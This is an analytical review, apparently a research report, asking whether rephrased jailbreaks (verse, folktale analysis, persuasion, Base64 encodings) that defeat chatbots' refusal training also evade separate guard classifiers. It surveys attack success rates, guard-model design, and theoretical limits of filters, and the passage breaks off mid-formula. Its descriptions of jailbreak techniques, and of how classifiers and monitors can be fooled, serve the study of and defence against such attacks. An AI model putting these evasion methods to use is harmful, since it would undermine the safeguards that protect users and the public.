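# Do rephrasings that get past a chatbot's refusals also get past separate content classifiers?

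## Refusing a request and classifying it are separate decisions

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that take in text and generate a likely continuation. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A prompt that gets the chatbot to answer such a request anyway is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but others only reword the request as, for example, a poem, a scene from a novel, archaic prose, or a memo in professional jargon. Researchers have found that putting a request in verse is sometimes enough to get it answered.

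Many companies that offer a chatbot also run a separate classifier, a model that labels or scores text as harmful or not but does not answer it. (Papers also call these classifiers "filters", "guardrails" or "moderation models".) A rephrasing that gets past the chatbot, such as a poem, might also get past the classifier. But the two models learn different tasks, usually from different data, so success against one is not yet evidence about the other.

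### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the standard recipe for refusal training, the training that makes a chatbot itself decline harmful requests. The developer pairs a set of harmful queries with refusals and a set of harmless queries with helpful answers, then trains the model further on both. The training procedure minimises

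$$\alpha \cdot L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot L_{\text{benign}}$$

where $L_{\text{harmful}}$ is small when the model gives high probability to the refusals, $L_{\text{benign}}$ is small when it gives high probability to the helpful answers, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A larger $\alpha$ buys resistance to jailbreaks and tends to cost more needless refusals.

That formula has no term for harm. It rewards refusals after certain texts, and the model generalises from those texts to similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that, during training, learning to refuse one harmful prompt leads the model to refuse others because it represents them similarly, and that it also starts refusing harmless prompts that resemble them. Xue and colleagues measured this effect on harmless prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training query,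 then gave the harmless remainders to the trained model. An "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 refused under 4% of them before training and 71% after training with $\alpha$ at 0.2. Lightly paraphrasing the remainders left the figure at 71%, while a heavier rewrite that also dropped several details lowered it to 45%.

Refusal therefore depends partly on incidental wording and content, and it weakens as a text moves away from the training examples, so an unusual style could plausibly get past it. This evidence is indirect, though, because all of those test queries were harmless and the light paraphrase changed almost nothing.

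Other ways of training refusal don't obviously fix this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and training on preferences between answers. The choice of method changed how three open models computed refusal internally. No method kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving behaviour that small edits can correct.

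### What a standalone classifier learns

Most current research classifiers are guard models, which are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to label text. Later guard models followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a dataset of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house attack testers had labelled by hand. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the category of harm. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score, and whoever runs the classifier picks the threshold above which it flags the text.

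Later guard models use far more data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.19 million samples. They are much smaller than the company's chatbots; the Qwen model that helped label the data has 235 billion parameters. The team also built matched pairs of prompts, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, to keep the classifier from treating "how to make" as a sign of danger. Xue and colleagues found this kind of surface association in refusal training. But the team generated many of its unsafe prompts around lists of typical keywords, which might teach the classifier to expect those words, and a harmful request written as a poem can avoid them.

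Some moderation systems use designs other than guard models. Older services such as Google's Perspective API sort text into a fixed set of labels. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) says they were never meant for long exchanges with a chatbot. In contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written policy that the operator supplies. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report* on gpt-oss-safeguard that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

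The models that make these separate decisions can still be related. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard was built from Meta's Llama models and WildGuard, another widely used guard model, from Mistral 7B. Chatbots are built from the same model families, so a guard model may have some of the same weaknesses.

### One request on its way through a service

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in the form of a ballad, for help stealing a tiger from a zoo. In a fully equipped service, an input classifier checks the prompt, the chatbot responds, and an output classifier checks the response. A human reviewer might also look at the exchange later. The attempt can fail at any of these points.

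The input classifier may detect the theft despite the rhymes, and it may also react to the disguise itself. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that labels jailbreak strategies in the same pass as harm, so an odd framing can in principle make a request more likely to be flagged as well as less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the classifiers of the AI company Anthropic, reports a design that needs less than a fortieth of the computation of its single large classifier for whole exchanges. Designs of this kind save computation by using a lighter screen to select which exchanges go to the larger classifier, so a ballad that gets past the screen never reaches the larger classifier.

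If the ballad gets past the classifier, the chatbot can still refuse. It can also misunderstand the request and write a harmless ballad about tigers, or give advice too vague to help anyone. In those two cases, the attacker fails even though the chatbot hasn't refused.

Anything the chatbot writes goes to the output classifier. The disguise may be gone by then, because a question in verse can draw an answer in plain prose. Inan and colleagues treat classifying questions and classifying replies as different tasks for a similar reason. In their example, a user's question about buying a tiger in America counts as safe, but the reply, which suggests stealing one from a zoo, counts as unsafe. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, a classifier can stop a response before the first word or partway through.

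Human review is slower, so an attacker who gets an answer may still lose the account days later. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes blocking responses that the company's filters flag as unsafe, which also triggers automated review and, where needed, human review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the same layers for a recent model with advanced hacking skills: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection after the fact.

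Anthropic passes some flagged requests to a less capable model, so a flagged user may still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 was still passing requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model in August 2026, though most questions in those fields are legitimate. The classifier is set to flag much harmless work in these fields, so a request it misses isn't necessarily harmful.

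From outside, a classifier's block is easy to confuse with the chatbot's own refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) stresses that the two are distinct, yet both reach the developer under the code "refusal", and only a further field identifies the classifier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software records a classifier's block under a different name, "content_filter". A tester who ignores the difference will count the classifier's blocks as the chatbot's refusals. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) asks operators to state which texts they filter, for which categories of harm, at what threshold and with what fallback. Without those details, nobody can tell which layer a given rephrasing got past.

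### Rephrasings, encodings and optimised strings

In this report, a rephrasing is a rewrite that keeps a request's meaning but changes its wording, style or framing, and that a fluent reader still understands immediately. The direct request is the plain-prose version. For example, a harmless direct request is "How do I get a red wine stain out of a white tablecloth?" An archaic rephrasing might be "Pray, by what art may one lift the stain of red wine from white linen?"

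An encoding attack hides the words themselves. The question about the tablecloth, written in Morse code, would be an example, since a reader has to decode it before understanding it. A small classifier may fail on it because it can't read Morse code, and that failure is little evidence of how it handles verse.

Machine-optimised strings come from a search program that tries many sequences of characters, keeps those that make the model more likely to answer, and appends the result to the plain question. The result often looks like gibberish. In *SoK*, a review of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that filters which measure how improbable a text is can catch unreadable strings but are of little use beyond them. A well-made poem is readable, so these filters would be of little use against it.

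Published categories often don't follow these distinctions. Wang and colleagues group word substitution, translation and encryption together as "implicit" jailbreaks, so a result for the whole group may not apply to rephrasings alone.

### Rates and thresholds

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer from the chatbot. A person or model, called the judge, decides which answers count as harmful, and judges vary a lot. Xue and colleagues searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted the rest as successes, a method that would count a harmless answer, such as a ballad about tigers, as a jailbreak.

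A classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its miss rate is the share it lets through, so the two add up to one. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. All three depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more harmful text, but also more harmless text. According to the guide by Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic prioritized robustness when tuning Fable 5's classifiers, and harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

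The setting can change Qwen3Guard's scores considerably. The model has a middle label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. The Qwen Team scored both modes by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Changing only the mode from strict to loose raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of user prompts, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another such benchmark.

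Whether a rephrasing gets past a classifier can depend on the classifier's threshold. Suppose a direct request scores 0.95 and the same request in verse scores 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, while a threshold of 0.8 flags only the direct request.

Refusal training has no such adjustable setting by default, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model to be able to refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as high-risk. A test on an ordinary account therefore may not predict how the model would respond to a flagged one.

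### What transfer means

Take a set of harmful requests and rephrase each one. Let $S$ be the event that the chatbot gave a harmful answer to a rephrasing, and $M$ the event that the classifier missed it. Let $M_0$ be the event that the classifier missed the direct request. Then

$$\text{transfer} = P(M \mid S) - P(M_0)$$

This measures how much more often the classifier misses rephrasings that worked on the chatbot than it misses plain requests. If the difference is zero, rephrasing helped the attacker get past the chatbot but not the classifier.

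The joint evasion rate is the share of all rephrasings that get past both the chatbot's refusals and the classifier, $P(S \text{ and } M) = P(S) \cdot P(M \mid S)$. This is the rate an operator should worry about, and it can rise steeply even with no transfer. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 requests.

| | Direct requests | Rephrased, no transfer | Rephrased, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
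| Harmful answers from the chatbot | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| Classifier's miss rate on those | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Transfer | (baseline) | 0 | 10 points |
| Joint evasion rate | 0.05% | 2% | 6% |

In the middle column, the classifier is exactly as good as before. Joint evasion is forty times higher because the chatbot used to stop nearly everything and no longer does. Someone who looked only at that rise would wrongly blame the classifier.

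Multiplying one paper's attack success rate by another paper's classifier miss rate also doesn't show how often rephrasings get past both systems. If 40% of rephrasings get past the chatbot's refusals and the classifier misses 15% of all the rephrasings, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. The product, 6%, is right only if the two failures are independent, and whether they are is largely the question here.

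A fairer comparison uses the direct versions of the same requests that succeed in verse, because those may be the milder requests, which the classifier tends to miss in plain prose too. For an output classifier, the baseline has to consist of harmful answers in plain prose, but a well-trained chatbot rarely gives such answers to direct requests. The Qwen Team had the same shortage when it collected training data, so it used models without refusal training to write unsafe responses.

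Papers define these terms differently. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past the guardrail, so their "attack success rate" is close to the joint evasion rate. Their "pass guardrail rate" is a miss rate. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate a "pass rate" without considering whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, so it is not a joint evasion rate.

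### Three questions that need different tests

Measuring transfer, as defined above, requires testing existing attacks on a classifier that played no part in their design. A researcher takes prompts that other people developed against chatbots, runs them through the classifier, and records whether each one gets past the chatbot and whether it gets past the classifier.

Another question is whether style alone changes the classifier's label. Researchers can test this without a chatbot by varying the wording of a text while keeping its meaning fixed. A classifier could be sensitive to style and still show no transfer, if the chatbot refuses or misunderstands the rewrites that the classifier mislabels.

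An attacker can also target the classifier itself, for example by trying many versions of a prompt and keeping those that get through. This is called an adaptive attack. *Data Security in Large Language Models* warns that prompts optimised against a deployed detector can bypass it. That can be true even of a classifier that catches every poem in a published collection, because those poems weren't written to evade it.

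## What studies of chatbots alone show

The claim that verse gets past chatbots' refusals rests mainly on one paper, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025). It came from Icaro Lab, a research group linked to the Italian company DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome. The team wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each of which sets a short scene in metaphor and ends with one explicit instruction. Eight concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six hacking, three manipulating people, and three AI systems escaping human control. The team sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were harmful.

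Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none. Each model's rate is a rough estimate because the test used only 20 poems. A model that gives harmful answers to 14% of such poems would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in a test of 20.

The paper has no result for the same 20 requests in plain prose, so we can't tell how much the verse contributed to the 62%. The poems are also labeled "Top 20" in the results table, which may mean that the team picked them from a larger set. If it picked the ones that worked, the average is higher than it would be for handwritten poems in general.

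### The same requests in prose and in verse

A second experiment in the paper does have a prose baseline. The team took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard equally, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem in a single pass, using five of the handwritten poems as style examples. Across the 25 models, the attack success rate was 8.08% for the original prompts and 43.07% for the poems.

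Comparing requests in verse with the same requests in prose gives much better evidence that the rewriting matters. On average, the rate of harmful answers rose about fivefold. This is more informative than the paper's headline figure of "up to 18 times", which only Qwen3-Max reached (from 2.93% to 55.44%). The rate rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by 3 for Anthropic's, though Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose. The rate rose for every kind of hazard, by between 25 points (sexual content) and 45 points (privacy).

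Three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them labelled it so. Five people also labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between people and models. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, so they graded their own answers too, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the verse. Under the rubric, an answer that willingly engaged with a harmful request was "unsafe" even if it contained no usable instructions.

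It's also unclear how well the poems kept the meaning of the original requests. The team discarded the poems that had left their hazard category, under 1% of the total. But a poem can stay in the "privacy" category and still ask for something different from the original request.

### Folktales and Portuguese verse

A follow-up paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), used 40 short cyberpunk stories with harmful material inside them. The researchers asked chatbots to analyse each story using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme, which divides Russian folktales into a fixed series of plot functions. A chatbot that does the analysis thoroughly ends up explaining the harmful material. Across the same 25 models plus a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, the average attack success rate was 71.3%.

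The table gives the attack success rates of some of the models in all four conditions.

| Model | Benchmark prompts in prose | Same prompts in verse | Handwritten poems | Folktales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 77% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3% | 55% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 43% | 70% | 88% |
| Grok 4 | 16% | 34% | 35% | 44% |
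| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 10% | 45% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 1% | 0% | 38% |
| All models tested | 8% | 43% | 62% | 71% |

In the bottom rows, GPT-5 nano resisted nearly all the verse but gave harmful answers to 38% of the folktales, so resistance to one style is weak evidence of resistance to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse on the handwritten poems than on the automatic ones. The comparison can't show whether this is because people write better attacks than DeepSeek-R1 does or because the handwritten poems ask for different things.

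The folktales are a borderline case of rephrasing, because they change the task as well as the style. They also put harmful details into the prompt itself, where an input classifier might detect them. The team predicted that the tales would do better than direct requests and ordinary fiction but reports results for neither, so there is no baseline, as with the handwritten poems. According to their captions, some of the breakdowns cover only the ten best-performing prompts, yet they give the same overall 71.3%, so it is unclear whether that figure covers all 40 tales.

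*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) proposes tests with Portuguese metres and Brazilian song forms but reports no experiment, so it doesn't show whether verse gets past refusals in Portuguese. It is mainly a critique of the poetry study. Queiroz objects that the study never varies metre, rhyme or figures of speech separately, so the effect might come from novelty or complexity and have little to do with verse. This description of the study's design seems right to me, and a later experiment took up the objection. Queiroz also objects that the study lacks results by model and by type of risk, but it has tables of both.

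### Taking the poems apart

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to find out which features of a poem get a harmful request past a model's refusals. They used a single model, Qwen3-14B, and 30 prose requests, each paired with a poem version. They took one poetic device at a time, such as alliteration, rhyme or metre, removed it from poems that had drawn harmful answers, and added it to prose that the model had refused. Then they checked whether the answer changed from harmful to safe or the reverse.

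No single device was necessary or sufficient. On average, adding or removing one changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. But those 7 requests got through because the team had replaced openly harmful words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself. When the team put the harmful terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes changed consistently. Swapping fairly neutral words had no such effect.

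The phrase "style alone" in the original paper's abstract is probably an overstatement. The poems combine an unusual form with softer vocabulary, and at least in this one model the vocabulary matters a good deal. A test of verse against a classifier would also need to separate the two, because the classifier's output could depend on particular words even if line breaks have no effect.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also print their instructions to DeepSeek-R1 for turning the benchmark prompts into verse. The instructions told it to make each poem ask for practical guidance, which some of the original prompts may not have done, so part of the rise from prose to verse could come from more pointed requests. On Qwen3-14B the rate rose from 10.44% to 46.92%, close to the average in the first study. But in a separate set of 20 matched pairs that the team labelled by hand, 7 poems and 6 prose requests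 drew harmful answers. That result gives no sign of a large effect, though 20 pairs are too few to rule out a real one.

### Persuasion

Before the poetry study, researchers had already gotten past refusals by translating requests into languages with little training data and by adding persuasive appeals. Sorokoletova and colleagues list persuasion among the common jailbreaks that models now learn to refuse, but recent work from the Wharton School suggests that it still sometimes works.

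In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the main test used 126,000 conversations about how to synthesise six tightly regulated substances, including steroids, opiates and stimulants. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation a substance and one of seven principles of persuasion. Half of the prompts contained persuasive language, and the other half were controls without it.

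The news site gentic.news reports that compliance rose from 35% to 51% in the 2026 study, with newer models complying less. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, had found a rise from 33.3% to 72.0% with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The smaller gain in 2026 might reflect better training, but the two studies used different models and requests. Compliance is also harder to define for the newer models because, as PsyPost notes, they often give partial information instead of refusing outright.

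Random assignment and a large control group make this study's design stronger than those of the studies using handwritten poems or folktales. But it tested only one type of request, and its manipulation adds pressure to the request without necessarily disguising it. A classifier that looks for a named drug might easily detect such a prompt.

### Retests on current models

All the models in the poetry study date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a retest on current models used persuasion instead of verse. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attacker model rewrote each request once, using strategies such as appeals to authority, with no feedback from the target. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

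The attack success rate was 3.00% for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% for Claude Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst, but some of the gap may come from the attack, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. An attack that searches through many versions of a prompt, using the target's replies as a guide, succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time. Fixed templates, which include ciphers, role-play and encyclopaedia-style framing, succeeded at most 0.17% of the time against the two models tested with them.

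Comparing these much lower rates with 62% is misleading, because the automatic poems had already worked on Anthropic's 2025 models only about 5% of the time, under a more lenient panel of judges. For verse itself, The Indian Express reported in 2026 that the Italian researchers had now tricked 31 systems with poetic language, but it gave no success rates.

### What this implies about classifiers

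Neither Icaro Lab nor Franco ran a standalone classifier on the prompts in their experiments. The Wharton study, as PsyPost describes it, also compared only the chatbots' answers. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues state that they did not assess downstream filters. None of these studies can show whether rephrasings that get past a chatbot's refusals also get past separate classifiers. Outsiders can't easily test this with the same prompts, because Icaro Lab has withheld the handwritten poems and the tales, though it offers researchers controlled access to material from the folktale study.

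Speaking about the layers of protection around Claude, an Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That may well be true, but the poetry results are not evidence for or against it.

Some of these chatbots may already have had classifiers around them, because Icaro Lab reached the models through their standard interfaces with each provider's default safety settings. If a provider ran a classifier by default, a blocked poem would have counted as a safe answer, and a successful poem would have got past both the classifier and the chatbot's own refusals. The published "attack success rate" for that provider would then be the rate of getting past both, and the chatbot alone might be weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would mean that Google's default filters, if any were active, stopped none of the 20 poems.

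The poetry paper doesn't record which providers had content classifiers turned on. It also describes its tests as "raw model inference", which is hard to reconcile with default settings on a commercial service. The low scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could therefore reflect refusal training, classifiers or both.

The retest has the same problem. Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of the persuasion and search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but classifier blocks or a fault in the gateway that carried the requests could have produced some of them. Franco says the study does not model output filters, but that doesn't show that none were running.

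The cleanest result comes from Qwen3-14B, which Sorokoletova and colleagues ran on their own hardware, with no provider in between. Rewriting the benchmark prompts as verse still raised the rate of harmful answers more than fourfold. Rephrasing can therefore defeat refusal training by itself, at least in a fairly small open model.

The way these studies count successes is, however, weak evidence that output classifiers would catch the harmful answers. In the poetry study, nearly all successes were answers that at least two of three language models labelled as harmful, so the same panel would have flagged them if it had been used as an output classifier. A real output classifier is usually smaller and has to keep its false positive rate low, so it might miss many of the answers that the panel caught. Harmful answers that the panel missed would also mostly have counted as safe, so the success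 rates leave out the answers that an output classifier would be most likely to miss.

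## Why the two might fail together, and why they might not

The studies of chatbots did not test classifiers, but explanations of why rephrasings work on chatbots suggest what to expect. A classifier will probably miss a poem that gets past a chatbot because of a weakness both share, such as little exposure to verse in training, but it may well catch one that succeeds because developers train chatbots to be helpful.

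### Safety training covers less than the model can do

The best-known explanation, mismatched generalisation, comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). A language model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text (pretraining) and later gets safety training on much less, so it has abilities that no safety example covers. An unusual input can draw on one of those abilities, and the model then answers a request it would have refused in plain wording.

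Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 harmful requests in Base64, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. Base64 is an encoding attack, but they put synonyms, such as "pilfer" for "steal", in the same category. Icaro Lab's poems also use softer vocabulary, and Sorokoletova and colleagues describe poetry as another case of the same failure.

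The evidence for this explanation is fairly indirect. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4 or Claude, so they designed attacks based on the idea and tested whether the attacks worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes mismatched generalisation as a hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

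The argument carries over easily to guard models, which also get their narrower training after pretraining. But a chatbot with no trained reaction to an input tends to answer it, because the rest of its training rewards answering. A guard model has to output "safe" or "unsafe" whatever it reads, so it could err in either direction on unfamiliar text. Mismatched generalisation therefore predicts that a classifier will make more mistakes on verse, but not whether it will miss harmful verse or flag harmless verse.

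Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give some evidence on which way classifiers err on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven open chatbots. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had learned from. On two other datasets, the probes caught only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts. They still labelled 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts correctly, so nearly all the drop in accuracy came from labelling harmful prompts harmless. Probes on the largest chatbots, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did no better.

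To find out what the probes had learned, the team then replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the team paraphrased the prompts, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. The probes were reacting largely to phrasing, which a rewrite in verse would change.

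That last step is an inference, since Wang, Wei and colleagues paraphrased only harmless prompts. A simple statistical model that counts words and short phrases also usually exceeded 95% accuracy on their training sets, so the probes could do well there by relying on wording alone. The Qwen Team's matched pairs of bomb and cake requests should make its guard models less dependent on wording.

### Whether the two have the same gaps

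If a developer trains the chatbot's refusals and the classifier on the same collection of plain harmful requests, a text that is unfamiliar to the chatbot is probably unfamiliar to the classifier too. If the collections differ, each system might catch what the other misses, even if neither collection includes verse. The probes that missed nearly every prompt in a new dataset show how badly a detector can do outside its training data, but also how much one set of harmful prompts can differ from another.

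A developer can also fix a weakness in one system and leave it in the other. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but at least one of their other attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. Adding poems to a classifier's training set might similarly fix its performance on poems without improving it much on folktales.

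### When the classifier can't follow the request

Most guard models are smaller than the chatbots they protect. Wei and colleagues argue that a less capable filter can miss a threat that the chatbot understands, so they call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave unclear answers to 91% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it couldn't read them. This made it safer than GPT-4 as a chatbot, but it would have been useless against Base64 as an input classifier for GPT-4.

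The gap only matters for requests that the chatbot can interpret and the classifier can't, and ordinary rephrasings probably aren't often that hard to interpret. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, interpreted the automatic poems well enough to give harmful answers to almost half of them. Guard models with 8 billion parameters aren't much smaller, and detecting that a poem concerns a dangerous topic should be easier than answering it in detail. Very dense metaphor or obscure professional jargon might still get past a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters.

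### A theorem about weak filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalized the capability gap as a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any program $G$ that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a chatbot $M'$ and an adversarial prompt writer $G'$, about as fast as $G$, whose prompts make $M'$ produce harmful output. No input filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can reliably tell these prompts from the ones $G$ writes. Formally, $M'$ needs time of roughly $t$ for each word, and the filter has less than $t^{\epsilon}$, for some fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1.

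The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers working in parallel. The version in the paper uses

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = p \cdot q$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes and $r$ is a random number. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$ and find $s$ almost at once. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square $r$ and then square the result again, $t$ times in a row.

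The adversarial writer $G'$ uses $s$ to scramble a harmful request into bits that look random. Language models use random bits to choose each next word, so $G'$ runs the innocent writer $G$ with the scrambled request in place of those bits. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. $M'$ recovers the bits from the words, takes the time needed to find $s$, then unscrambles the request and answers it. A filter without that much time cannot detect the hidden request.

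Ordinary rephrasings don't meet these conditions. Ball and colleagues prove that a chatbot like $M'$ can exist, not that any commercial chatbot resembles it, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The hidden request also takes a long calculation to read, whereas a fluent reader understands a rephrasing immediately. The theorem concerns how running times grow, so it gives no error rate for a particular pair, such as an 8-billion-parameter guard model and a 235-billion-parameter chatbot.

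Two further theorems cover stronger filters, including ones slower than the chatbot, but they apply only if the chatbot cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Ball and colleagues answer the objection that this is artificial by arguing that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, thieves used one such weakness to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. This argument is a good reason to distrust a claim that an input filter will stop every possible attack, but it doesn't help estimate how many poems Llama Guard misses.

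### A classifier doesn't have to be helpful

Wei and colleagues proposed a second explanation for jailbreaks, competing objectives, which fits classifiers less well. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. Two of their attacks restricted the form of the answer so that a normal refusal would break the user's instructions. With these attacks, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% and 25% of requests. When they changed one attack to ask for a neutral opening and reversed the rules in the other, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. The changed prompts looked about as strange as the originals, so the conflict seems to have mattered more than the strangeness.

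A classifier doesn't write an answer, so instructions about the answer don't apply to it. Much of the flattery and pressure in persuasive prompts shouldn't apply either, at least when the harmful request is still stated openly.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists appeals to education or research as examples of competing objectives. But a request's purpose also partly determines whether it is harmful, and a classifier that ignored purpose would flag many real students and researchers. A claimed purpose could therefore lower a classifier's score even though nobody trained the classifier to please the user.

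An output classifier has another advantage, because it can check the chatbot's answer without having to interpret the rephrased request. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the automatic poems, was even told to make them ask for answers that did not rhyme. An answer in prose looks much more like an output classifier's training data. To be of much use to the attacker, it usually also has to name the materials or steps that the poem left vague.

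Encoding attacks can disguise the answer as well. The Base64 attack included a request to reply in Base64. Without that request, its success rate dropped from 34% to 9% on GPT-4 and from 38% to 0% on Claude v1.3. The most effective version would therefore be the hardest for an output classifier to read. A rephrasing that requests a story or poem could also disguise the answer, though less effectively.

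Ball and colleagues also prove that for every chatbot, there is another of similar speed whose outputs count as harmful under some standard, but which no efficient output filter can distinguish from the first chatbot's outputs. This applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that case.

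### Recognising harm and refusing it

A chatbot might answer a harmful request written as a poem because it fails to detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. In the second case, a similar model used as a classifier could still catch the poem. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference inside three open chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

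Chat software adds fixed markers after the user's text to indicate where the model's reply should start. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal activity at the end of the user's text with its activity after those markers. Activity at the end of the text was similar for harmful requests, whether or not the model refused them, while activity after the markers was similar for refused requests, whether or not they were harmful.

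To test whether the difference was causal, the researchers asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. When they shifted the model's internal activity in the direction typical of harmful requests, the model began to answer "Certainly". When they shifted it in the direction typical of refusals, the answer generally stayed "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model decline a request without making it treat the request as dangerous.

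The team also built a detector from the activity at the end of the request. Its score is

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

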